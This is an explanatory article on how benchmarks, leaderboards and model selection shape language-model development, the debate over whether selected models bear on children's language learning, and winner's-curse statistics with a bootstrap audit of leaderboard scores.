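# How benchmark leaderboards and follow-up studies shape which language models are selected and refined

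## From a training run to a model that others build on

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. For every model developers release, they make many others that they don't, such as small trial versions, copies saved partway through training, and variants that differ in a single setting. At each stage, somebody compares results, keeps the better models and drops the others. This selection is based mostly on scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems.

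A model's architecture is the structure of its network, including the number of layers, how each layer draws on earlier parts of the text (attention), and how the network keeps the values it computes within range (normalisation). The model's weights are the numbers that fill this structure. There are often billions of them, and they start out random. Training feeds the network text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the correct next token becomes more probable. From time to time, the developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

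Most companies publish little about what happens between the first trial and the release. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published far more about Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' development stage by stage, including some of what the team tried and rejected.

### Small trials

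The Olmo 3 team reused the architecture of Olmo 2, a transformer like most current language models, and changed little beyond the length of text that the network handles and the attention pattern that limits the computation needed for long texts. Reusing an architecture is normal practice. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the openly available models, the first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, Llama 3 from Llama 2, and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3.

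So other people have made many of the choices before a project begins. The German consortium behind Soofi S, a German and English model, reused the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, give three reasons: existing software already runs that architecture efficiently, it is fast on long texts, and sharing it lets them isolate the effect of their own training data. Software support gives widely used designs an advantage that is unrelated to how well they learn.

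Developers test changes to the inherited design with ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component and measure the effect. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred ablations for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. They typically used 100 billion tokens of text each, compared with 11 trillion for the final run. The engineers followed the rule "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps". Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 276,480 for the main run.

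The engineers reject a change that hurts performance at small scale because they trust that kind of result to carry over to large scale. They test apparent improvements for longer. This is sensible, but a team that works this way never tests the rejected changes at full size. It would miss a design that helps only at that size or only with settings tuned to it.

Benchmarks also shape a model's training data, before there is a finished model to grade. To choose the blend of web pages, scientific papers and code for Olmo 3, the team trained many tiny models with 30 million weights each, every one on a different blend. Because models this small do no better than chance on hard questions, the team measured how much probability each one assigned to the correct answers. It then fitted a formula that predicts this probability from the blend, and used the formula to find the blend with the best predicted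 average. When the team switched to benchmarks that stressed mathematics, coding or general questions, the procedure produced blends that favoured those skills.

For a later stage of training, the team considered 25 sources of mathematical text, tested them in 80 short runs and kept five. One of the five was TinyMATH, for which the team generated a hundred new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. The team then tested complete candidate mixes in five rounds of longer runs, and the average benchmark score rose from 49.7 in the first round to 53.1 in the last. In a side experiment, a mix heavy in mathematics and code scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 57.3 for the mix that the team kept, but only 65.9 on a group of question-answering tasks, against 73.1. A team that gave more weight to mathematics could have chosen the other mix from the same results and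 released a different model.

### Full runs and saved copies

Full-scale runs cost too much to repeat often. The larger Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The team still ran one late stage twice, with different random seeds, and then merged the two resulting models by averaging their weights. The merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on mathematics than the two originals, so the team chose to continue with it. Early tests of merging on the smaller Olmo 3 showed no similar gain, and the team used a single run for that model.

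These stages produce a base model, a pretrained model that its makers or others then adapt. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as examples of step-by-step reasoning. The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates side by side for fine-tuning (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and evaluated the results before choosing a checkpoint. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. After the first release, it continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

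Most model versions that developers reject leave no public record. Engineers at Hugging Face complain that published reports "only show what worked". Droste and colleagues, however, reported that they trained Soofi S for a final 300 billion tokens, saw no clear benchmark gain and set those checkpoints aside.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much of this work stays hidden. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares over roughly the following year were 12.3% and 22.6%. The estimates have wide margins, but final runs were clearly the smaller part of spending at all three companies. The percentages can't be converted into a count of discarded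 models, because of those margins and because the rest of the money also paid for synthetic data and basic research.

### The comparison table

The paper or release note for the selected model includes a table comparing its scores with those of rival models, usually with the best scores in bold. The developers also choose which rivals, benchmarks and checkpoint to include.

Ettinger and colleagues compare the larger Olmo 3 base model with eleven others and call it the best fully open model of its size, meaning that its training data is public as well as its weights. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download but whose data is private, score higher on code. Some gaps are smaller than the value of a single test problem. On HumanEval, Olmo 3 scores 65.8, Qwen 2.5 scores 65.6 and Mistral Small 3.1 scores 65.5, and each of the 164 problems is worth about 0.6 points.

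To avoid fooling itself, the team did not run four of its benchmarks until the model was finished, so their scores could not influence decisions during development. Developers also select benchmarks by how useful they are. The team had dropped some tests, such as BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, because their scores varied too much to guide decisions.

A published model becomes a standard for later models to beat. Droste and colleagues compare Soofi S with 15 other base models and put it 1.5 points ahead of Olmo 3 on English benchmarks. They scored Soofi S at a checkpoint they had selected, but scored rivals with several public checkpoints at the last one, which may slightly favor Soofi S. Chemla and Nefdt argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) that the model with the most figures in bold in such tables gets the most attention and attracts the follow-up studies.

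### Leaderboards

A leaderboard makes the same comparison in public and keeps it up to date. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025), a guide to choosing a model for further training, describes two kinds. One runs every model through the same fixed tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard accepted models from anyone and gave them all the same questions in the same order. When some of its tests became too easy, it replaced them. HELM, from Stanford University, takes no public submissions, and its staff choose the models.

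The other kind ranks models by users' votes. On Arena, earlier called LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The names appear only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model gets a number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

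P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b)).

B has a 50% chance of winning a vote if the two models are equally strong, 73% if its strength is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose A and B have met 1,000 times and B has won 600. With no other votes, B's best-fitting lead over A is the natural logarithm of 600/400, about 0.41. If C beats B at the same rate, the two leads add up to 0.81, and the method predicts that C would beat A 69% of the time, even if the two have never met. A site can therefore rank many models without comparing every pair. The method assumes that strength is a single number, so the ratings cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

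The fit uses all votes at once, so the order in which they arrive makes no difference, as TTS Arena's *Ranking* points out for a similar site that compares speech generators. In a last, cosmetic step, LMArena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, according to its *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

Every rating has a margin of error. In sample output from *Arena-Rank*, the public version of LMArena's ranking code, OpenAI's o3 is rated 1,079, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086, and DeepSeek's R1 is rated 1,074, with an interval from 1,067 to 1,082. The intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain why o3 ranks higher.

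Companies also use Arena to choose among models before release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a company enter several unreleased variants under code names. Each stays up until it has enough votes for a stable rating, at least 1,000, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then sends the results to the company privately and removes the variant. Only variants that the company releases get public scores, and these stay marked "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates undisclosed private tests and selective score reporting, and disputes whether such testing has been fair.

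### What others do with a released model

Once a model's weights are public, outside developers can choose whether to build on it. Some make derivatives, which are models adapted from a base model by fine-tuning, merging or other methods. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a derivative that starts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and averages two parent checkpoints of the same lineage. This kind of averaging requires matching architectures, so the derivative stays within its base model's family.

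Research on derivative models concentrates on base models that many people have already fine-tuned. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merges 12 public fine-tuned checkpoints for each of four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. It could not have used a base model that few people had fine-tuned.

Olmo's open record also attracts researchers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 early checkpoints of a small Olmo 2 model and 20 from the first training stage of Olmo 3 to trace how a model's internal workings develop. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses Olmo 3 as the baseline for a model that combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The hybrid scores 55.1 on mathematics and 32.4 on code, compared with 54.6 and 30.9 for Olmo 3.

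A model can stay in wide use without high benchmark scores. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was the most downloaded language model in the list that Sayed and Schuldt took from Hugging Face on 30 September 2025, with 11.6 million downloads. Later models outscore it by a wide margin. Its small size and people's long familiarity with it probably explain more of those downloads than any ranking does.

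### Three effects of selection

Choosing a model by its benchmark score tends to inflate that score. If a team tests ten checkpoints of equal ability, one will come out on top by chance, and its score will overstate what the model can do. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Repeated use of one test set adds another error, adaptive overfitting, in which developers make changes that improve results on those questions but not on new ones. Both errors make the score too high, whether or not the chosen model is better than the ones it replaced.

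Selection also changes which models exist and get used, and it would do so even if every score were exact. Olmo 3 used five of 25 candidate sources of mathematical text. Of the competing designs inside Nvidia, only the one chosen for Nemotron led to a German successor.

Selection also affects which models researchers study. A claim about "language models" may rest on Llama, Qwen and Olmo, which researchers chose because they scored well, had many derivatives or had open records. The claim may hold for those families but not for networks that nobody kept.

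The last point matters beyond engineering, because scientists also use language models to study what it takes to learn a language. They are interested in the learner, which is an architecture together with its initial weights and training procedure, before it sees data. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others from the same data. Chemla and Nefdt argue that today's models are optimised twice, once by training and once by selection, and conclude that the models that survive selection are not a random sample of learners. This is literally true, since nobody drew them at random, but it leaves open whether the survivors differ systematically from the learners that could have been built and, if they do, whether selection is the reason.

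## The argument that language models are optimised twice

Children acquire their native language by about the age of five, from a fairly small sample. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put the sample at no more than about ten million words a year. Noam Chomsky and other generative linguists argue that so little evidence leaves too many possible grammars open, so children must start with innate knowledge that narrows the choice. They call this knowledge universal grammar and the argument for it the poverty of the stimulus. Language models seem to count against this argument, because they write grammatical text although nobody programmed universal grammar into them.

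Training a model resembles a child's learning, but Chemla and Nefdt object that this comparison leaves out selection. Natural selection shaped the child's species, and researchers similarly use benchmarks to select which models to refine. A model's success is therefore evidence of what a selected learner can do, and much weaker evidence about learners in general.

### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the claim that every learner has biases. Any finite set of sentences fits many grammars, so something other than the sentences must determine which one the learner acquires. In this sense, neither people nor language models are general learners.

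The two optimisations come next. Training adjusts the weights w of a given learner to lower a quantity called the loss:

L(w) = −(1/T) × (the sum, over all T tokens of the training text, of log P(token | earlier tokens)).

The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Selection then works on the learners themselves. If w\*(a) stands for the weights that learner a ends up with after training, and S for a benchmark score, selection amounts to

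keep the learner a with the highest S(w\*(a)), among all the learners that people have tried.

The score S is not part of the loss, but it helps determine which learner developers keep, so Chemla and Nefdt regard benchmarks as implicit objectives of today's models. The formula is a simplification, because nobody carries out the selection as a single calculation and developers also consider cost and software support.

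Selection can shape designs over time only if the result of one comparison influences what people build next. It does so because the top model in a results table attracts follow-up studies, which refine its design and leave its rivals unchanged. After many such steps, and what Chemla and Nefdt describe as millions of tested models, the learners in use are neither a random sample nor standard equipment.

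The argument applies to both successes and failures. If a model masters a rule of grammar, selection may have given it a helpful bias, so its success doesn't prove that children could learn the rule without such a bias. The biases of that particular line of designs may also cause a model to fail, so a failure doesn't prove that children have an innate bias for the rule.

Chemla and Nefdt also describe a test that nobody had tried when they wrote: sampling learners at random and seeing how well they acquire language. If most of them did about as well as the models that survived selection, selection would have contributed little. The test is hard to set up because random sampling requires a list of possible learners and a probability for each, and a list drawn from published designs would already reflect the effects of selection.

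Kodner and colleagues had made part of this case a year earlier. They asked why engineers would constantly adjust the layers, architecture and settings of neural networks if the networks were unconstrained. These adjustments are good evidence that designs differ in what they learn, but not that the differences favour human grammar. That claim is harder to establish, and the dispute about children depends on it.

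### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem from learning theory formalises the claim about biases. It shows that every learner predicts unseen cases equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, three binary digits can form eight inputs, from 000 to 111. A rule labels each input 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of five inputs and has to predict the other three. Eight rules fit the five known labels, one for each way of labelling the other three inputs. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these rules makes all three predictions correct, three make two correct, three make one correct, and one makes none correct. The average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as for tossing a coin. A learner can do better only if the true rule is one it tends to favour.

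In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) argue that neural networks cannot be better than other methods on all conceivable problems, so their success must come from biases that suit the problems people actually have. They attribute those biases to the history of the field, in which researchers kept what worked.

The theorem supports only part of that. It establishes that a successful learner has suitable biases, but not where they came from or whether they concern language. A preference for simple rules would help with grammar, images and weather records, provided simple rules are common in all three.

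A bias can also favour some hypotheses without ruling out others. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from learning theory. Older theory predicted that a network flexible enough to memorise its training data would do badly on new data. As networks grow, their error on new data first falls and then rises, as predicted, but with further growth it falls again. This pattern, called double descent, surprised learning theorists. Futrell and Mahowald explain it by a soft preference for simple hypotheses, meaning that the network could represent complicated ones but tends not to settle on them. They think this preference probably comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

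If they are right, a very large class of networks has the preference, including networks that nobody selected. That would give a rival explanation for at least some of the biases that Chemla and Nefdt attribute to selection.

### Variation, heredity and selection

Kaznatcheev and Kording set out the evolutionary comparison in more detail. Their population consists of the papers and code that appear each year at large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. The networks vary in how many layers they have and in which function, such as tanh or ReLU, they use to transform the values they compute. Researchers copy these traits from earlier papers, which provides heredity. Over time ReLU became more common and tanh rarer, which suggests selection.

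In this scheme, training corresponds to the development of an organism from its genes. Later papers inherit the description of an algorithm, and each new model has to learn its own weights through training.

Kaznatcheev and Kording also answer the obvious objection that mutations are random while engineers have ideas. They reply that variation in animal traits isn't random either, because development makes some variations more likely than others. They are especially interested in inventions that make further change easier. For example, programmers once had to write separate code for the loss and its derivatives, and a mismatch could ruin the model. Software now works out the derivatives automatically, so researchers can change the loss without causing such a mismatch. An invention like this can spread through the field even if it doesn't make any single network better at grammar.

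Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that they measured nothing and don't know what the equivalent of a gene is in their comparison. The unit that survives could be the paper, the code or the scientist, who may write similar papers for an entire career. They suggest studying rejected conference papers to learn what selection eliminates.

Open-weight models complicate the comparison further. A team that fine-tunes Qwen starts with its weights as well as its design, so the new model inherits what Qwen learned in training, as if a child were born knowing what its parent had learned. The fine-tuned model is therefore poor evidence about learning from scratch.

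In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) instead describe training itself as an evolutionary process. In their account, the possible settings of the weights are the population, each small adjustment is a mutation, and errors in predicting text are the selection pressure. They conclude that training is not comparable to a child's learning at all, and that the models therefore have no bearing on how children acquire language. The analogy fits badly in one important respect, because mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent calculates for every weight which direction will lower the loss. The argument from selection among designs works even if training is learning in the ordinary sense, so it doesn't need this analogy.

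### How much selection can build in

Neither evolutionary account estimates how much selection could have contributed, but the number of candidate models sets a rough upper limit. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. Twenty halvings reduce a list of about a million to one (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so choosing one model from a million provides at most about 20 bits. With ten million candidates, the limit rises only to about 23 bits.

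This is far less information than training supplies. At 16 bits per weight, the 7 billion weights of the smaller Olmo 3 take up 112 billion bits. One round of selection could not encode a dictionary or a detailed grammar in a learner.

It could settle 20 yes-or-no questions about design, though, and a single one can matter a great deal. Kodner and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted two rules. One rule was hierarchical (it depended on how parts nest inside larger parts), and the other was linear (it depended only on order). Transformers apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, and so did LSTMs with attention. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step. Without attention, they inferred the linear rule, so one yes-or-no design choice was enough to change how they generalised.

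The number of bits limits how rare a selected property can be, but has little to do with how important the property is. If one learner in a thousand has a helpful bias, a pool of a million contains about a thousand such learners, and a good test will identify one. If only one in a billion has it, the chance that the pool contains any is about 0.1%.

Repeated rounds can convey more information, as long as each starts from the previous winner. Ten rounds with a million variants each convey up to 200 bits. Splitting the same number of trials into successive rounds can also convey more. A million trials give at most 20 bits in a single round, but up to about 1,330 bits in a hundred rounds of 10,000.

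The gains add up in this way only if they come in steps. Suppose a useful bias needs 40 particular design choices. Two rounds of a million candidates each can reach it if the first 20 choices already raise the score, since the first round then keeps them and the second adds the rest. If the choices help only when all 40 are in place, there is no partial gain to select in the first round. The benchmarks also have to keep rewarding the same thing. When a leaderboard replaces its tests, a later round may undo earlier gains.

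In practice, selection conveys much less than these limits:

- Scores are noisy. If the thousand best of a million models are too close to tell apart, the choice among them is luck, and about 10 of the 20 bits carry no information about quality.
- Many trials vary things that no later model inherits, such as the random seed.
- Many others concern the data. The Olmo 3 team's choice of five sources of mathematical text out of 25 was a choice among 53,130 combinations, or nearly 16 bits, but it changed what the model learned from and left the architecture alone.
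- A yes-or-no decision to keep a change conveys at most one bit. Hugging Face's hundred-odd ablations for SmolLM3 would have contributed something over a hundred bits if each had ended in such a decision and both outcomes had been equally likely every time. The team's rule of rejecting whatever didn't help makes that unlikely.

The limit applies only to choosing among candidates. An engineer who builds a grammar into a network adds all the information in that grammar before any comparison takes place. So what the engineers put in also matters, as does whether the benchmarks favoured designs with some linguistics built in.

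### Whether people selected for language

Some earlier networks did have linguistic structure built in. Futrell and Mahowald describe designs that combined words according to a sentence's parse tree, the diagram that shows which words form phrases. This structure made networks generalise more like people and let them learn from somewhat less text. The field nevertheless moved from designs tailored to one subject to flexible networks that learn quickly from large amounts of data.

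Benchmark scores gave developers little reason to keep biases specific to language, because the scores measure the final result, however much text the model needed. Kodner and colleagues note that learning from small amounts of text was never a central goal of the field. A bias that helps a child who has heard 30 million words may make no visible difference to a model trained on trillions of tokens, and a design that includes it may run more slowly. Selection could well have removed such biases.

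Transformers also train faster than recurrent networks, an advantage unrelated to grammar. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, processes its training text one token at a time, because each step depends on the one before. A transformer processes all the positions at once, which suits graphics processors. Kaznatcheev and Kording list the transformer among the inventions that made change easier, because designers no longer had to trade the structure of the network against the need to spread the work over many processors. Faster training allows more text for the same money, which tends to raise scores on most benchmarks, so transformers could have been selected for their speed alone.

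Engineers now also use transformers for images and protein sequences. A bias useful only for human language would hardly have carried over so well, but a broader one might have, and it could still help with grammar. In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give the example of information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. They call language models domain-general learners, meaning that the models' biases do not limit them to learning language.

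In at least one setting, people do select models for learning grammar from limited text. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams train models on 100 million or 10 million words. The organisers score the results partly on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. According to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the best entry in the 100-million-word track of the first challenge came within about 3% of human performance on BLiMP. Changes to the architecture helped more than presenting the text in a planned order.

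The argument about implicit objectives is strong here. If researchers adopt the winning architecture and then cite its grasp of grammar as evidence about unbiased learners, they are citing the ability for which it was selected. In commercial models, benchmarks lead to grammatical bias much less directly.

### The dispute over innate biases

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi (2023) argues that language models succeeded without anyone having to build in any of the innate principles that Chomsky's school considered necessary. These include the binding principles, which govern what a pronoun can refer to, and island constraints, which limit the parts of a sentence that a speaker can ask about.

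Piantadosi does not claim that the models are free of bias. Any model has tendencies, and architectures that are equally powerful in principle perform differently in practice. Piantadosi sees this as an opportunity, because each architecture is a hypothesis about how the mind may work, and comparing architectures tests the assumptions behind them. On this view, the success of attention over rival architectures is a finding about language. That inference is safe only if attention succeeded because it captures language better, and its training speed may have contributed as much.

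The selection argument exposes a gap in Piantadosi's case, because a principle can be present in a learner without anyone having put it there on purpose. The size of the gap depends on the principle. Selection could easily have produced a general preference for nested structure, since a choice as simple as adding attention seems to affect it. It is less likely to have produced the binding principles, because varying the number of layers or the type of normalisation is unlikely to yield a network that has them before training. Piantadosi also cites work suggesting that knowledge of syntax takes few bits compared with knowledge of meaning. This makes it more conceivable that selection could supply some syntax, but a grammar that takes few bits to describe may still be extremely rare among network designs.

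At the other end of the dispute, according to Millière, the linguist Roni Katzir regards language models as tools for prediction, not explanations. The case against Piantadosi rests partly on rules that children master but models have missed. One concerns sentences with two joined clauses. English allows "the book that Ann bought and that Ben read", where both verbs lack their object, but not "the book that Ann bought and that Ben read a newspaper". In 2023, ChatGPT preferred a sentence that broke this rule to one that followed it. The objection is about what a learner can pick up from as much language as a child hears, so it would remain even if newer and larger models got the rule right, as they may well do.

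The selection argument weakens this case too. A transformer's failure to learn the rule shows that transformers lack the bias children have. It doesn't show that the bias is an innate principle of grammar, since another general-purpose learner, perhaps one that scored worse on benchmarks years ago, might have learned it.

Millière argues that language models undermine the strong claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples without innate grammatical knowledge. But they don't yet show that children learn without it, and Millière calls the refutation of Chomsky "somewhat premature". On this account, networks are not blank slates, but ordinary "vanilla" transformers and LSTMs have only general biases, none specific to language. Chemla and Nefdt would dispute the word "vanilla", because a design that has come through years of selection is not a neutral default.

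Some of the evidence Millière reviews suggests that selection has not built in everything useful. In one experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 9.6 million words of speech to children. Neither learned the hierarchical rule for forming English yes-or-no questions, and both tended to rely on word order or particular words. In another, McCoy and Griffiths transferred the strong biases of a different kind of statistical model into a neural network, which then did better than standard networks on several points of syntax. If selection had already tuned standard designs to learn grammar from little text, there should have been less room for improvement. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) points out that researchers have done little testing between 10 and 50 million words, the range closest to what young children hear, so the question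 is still open at the scale that matters most.

Futrell and Mahowald, by contrast, argue that the models are evidence against the idea that innate biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute, but not against innate biases in general. This view holds up fairly well against the selection argument because it already allows for biases in the models. It would be undermined if selection had given transformers a bias that helps only with language, but their success with images and proteins makes that unlikely.

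Selection could become a more serious problem in research on "impossible" languages, which are artificial languages that break patterns linguists believe all human languages follow. Linguists want to know whether these languages are harder for models to learn, as they are for people. The results are disputed. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that models often learn them just as well as real languages.

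Kallini and Potts (2025) propose a research cycle in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, study the models' biases, look for architectures that separate the two kinds better, and repeat the process. They might, for example, limit a model's nearly perfect memory for earlier words, in the hope that it would favour local patterns as human languages do.

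Chemla and Nefdt warn that this kind of selection weakens the evidence. Once researchers have chosen an architecture because it struggles to learn impossible languages, its struggles no longer show that an ordinary learner shares human limits. Kallini and Potts can answer that they want a tool for forming hypotheses about human learning, and that its value depends on how well those hypotheses hold up. They also hope eventually to use the models' behaviour as evidence about languages whose status is unknown. To do that, they would need to test the final architecture on languages that weren't used to choose it.

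## Statistical theory of choosing models by score

A benchmark score that helped decide which model to keep is no longer a fair measure of that model. The languages in Kallini and Potts's research cycle raise the same problem.

Scores can be too high for three reasons. The winner's curse comes from luck in the ranking, adaptive overfitting comes from repeated use of one test set, and contamination comes from training text that includes web pages with the test questions. A contaminated model can score well from memory, even if nobody has ever compared it with another model.

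Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination, but it doesn't prevent errors from luck or adaptive overfitting. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that luck inflates the top score even when uncontaminated models take a hidden test only once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that hiding the test doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting either. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) makes the same point and distinguishes adaptive overfitting from leaks into training data.

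Scores inflated by luck, adaptive overfitting or contamination all tend to fall on fresh questions of the same kind, so a fall alone doesn't identify its cause, though the pattern of falls may help. Luck matters less on longer tests and mostly affects models at the top and bottom of a ranking. Adaptive overfitting can grow with the number of rounds of feedback. Contamination can affect a model at any rank, but not if its training data predates the questions.

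### The winner's curse

A model's true accuracy t is the share of all possible tasks of a certain kind that it would solve. Its score on a benchmark of n tasks is t plus an error that depends on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. If the tasks are independent, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(t(1 − t)/n).

Although the error in any single model's score averages zero, the highest of several scores is too high on average, because a model is more likely to come first when its error is positive.

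If N models have the same true accuracy, the winner is simply the one with the largest error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overstatement as

overstatement = standard error × m(N),

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all N do is Φ(x) to the power N, and m(N) is the mean of that distribution. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

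If ten models each have a true accuracy of 75% and are tested on a benchmark of 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25/500) = 0.0194, or 1.94 points. The largest of ten independent, roughly normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, or 3.0 points here, so the best of the ten should score about 78% on average. The top score overstates that model's true accuracy unless none of the ten errors is positive, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

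This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, but models tend to fail on the same tasks. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, each error is the sum of two parts:

error = standard error × (√ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part).

The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which model wins, and it averages zero. Only the models' own parts contribute to the winner's curse, so the expected overstatement is the standard error times √(1 − ρ) times m(N). For ρ = 0.75, the square root is 0.5, and the overstatement halves to 1.5 points.

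ρ is hard to determine. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model. Pooling the questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, gave 0.90. But the Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by an average that gives each benchmark equal weight, and for such an average the correlation was only 0.46. The difference comes from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. GSM8K is much shorter than MMLU and therefore noisier, so it accounted for 91% of the variance of the equal-weight average, and the models' errors on it correlated at only 0.40, compared with 0.94 on MMLU. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation for the equal-weight average rose to 0.92. In the example with ten models, the overstatement is 2.2 points at a correlation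 of 0.46 and 0.8 points at 0.92.

Real differences between models also reduce the overstatement. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that the overstatement is worst when the models are equal. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) found in simulations that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. In an example from Xu and colleagues with two models and 500 tasks, the winner's score is less than 0.01 points too high on average if the true accuracies are 50% and 60%. If they are 50% and 50.5%, it is about 1.2 points too high, and the worse model wins 43% of the time.

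Choosing the top scorer still makes sense despite the winner's curse, because the winner tends to be better than the average model, though by less than its score suggests. Arbuzov also covers models that differ in quality and uses the reliability λ, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality. On average, λ is also the share of the winner's lead over the average model that is real. Suppose that ten models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, the same as the errors in their scores. Then λ is 0.5, and the winner should score about 4.2 points above the average model. About half of that lead, 2.1 points, is real, and the rest is luck.

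When designs score nearly the same, though, which one gets the follow-up studies depends largely on luck. Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were too small to establish that the higher-ranked model was better, even before adjusting for selection.

### An audit of 14 leaderboards

Nobody knows the true accuracies behind a real leaderboard, so the formulas above can't correct it directly. Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement with a bootstrap, which treats a benchmark's tasks as a stand-in for all possible tasks and draws new samples from them:

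1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement. From N rows, draw m = N^0.9 rows (268 if the benchmark has 500 tasks). Each row contains every model's result on that task, which preserves the correlations between models.
3. Score and rank the models on the drawn tasks.
4. At each rank, take the model's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full benchmark. At the top rank, the difference is usually positive.
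5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each rank.
6. Multiply the average by √(m/N), about 0.73 for 500 tasks, because small samples are noisier than the full benchmark.
7. Subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the gaps on the published leaderboard are already partly due to luck, and with full-size draws too much of that luck would count as real differences in ability. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh the small gaps, so models of roughly equal ability change places freely.

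SWE-bench Verified, the largest leaderboard for software tasks in the audit, tests whether models can fix 500 real problems from 12 public code projects. In February 2026 it had 173 entries, each a language model combined with software that lets it work on code. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. Across the draws, the two leaders ranked first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry did so 26.4% of the time.

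Xu and colleagues also give each entry the range of ranks that covers the central 80% of its results. They then work down the leaderboard, grouping entries into one tier as long as all their ranges share a rank. The top tier has thirteen entries.

Results for other benchmarks in the audit varied widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
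| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
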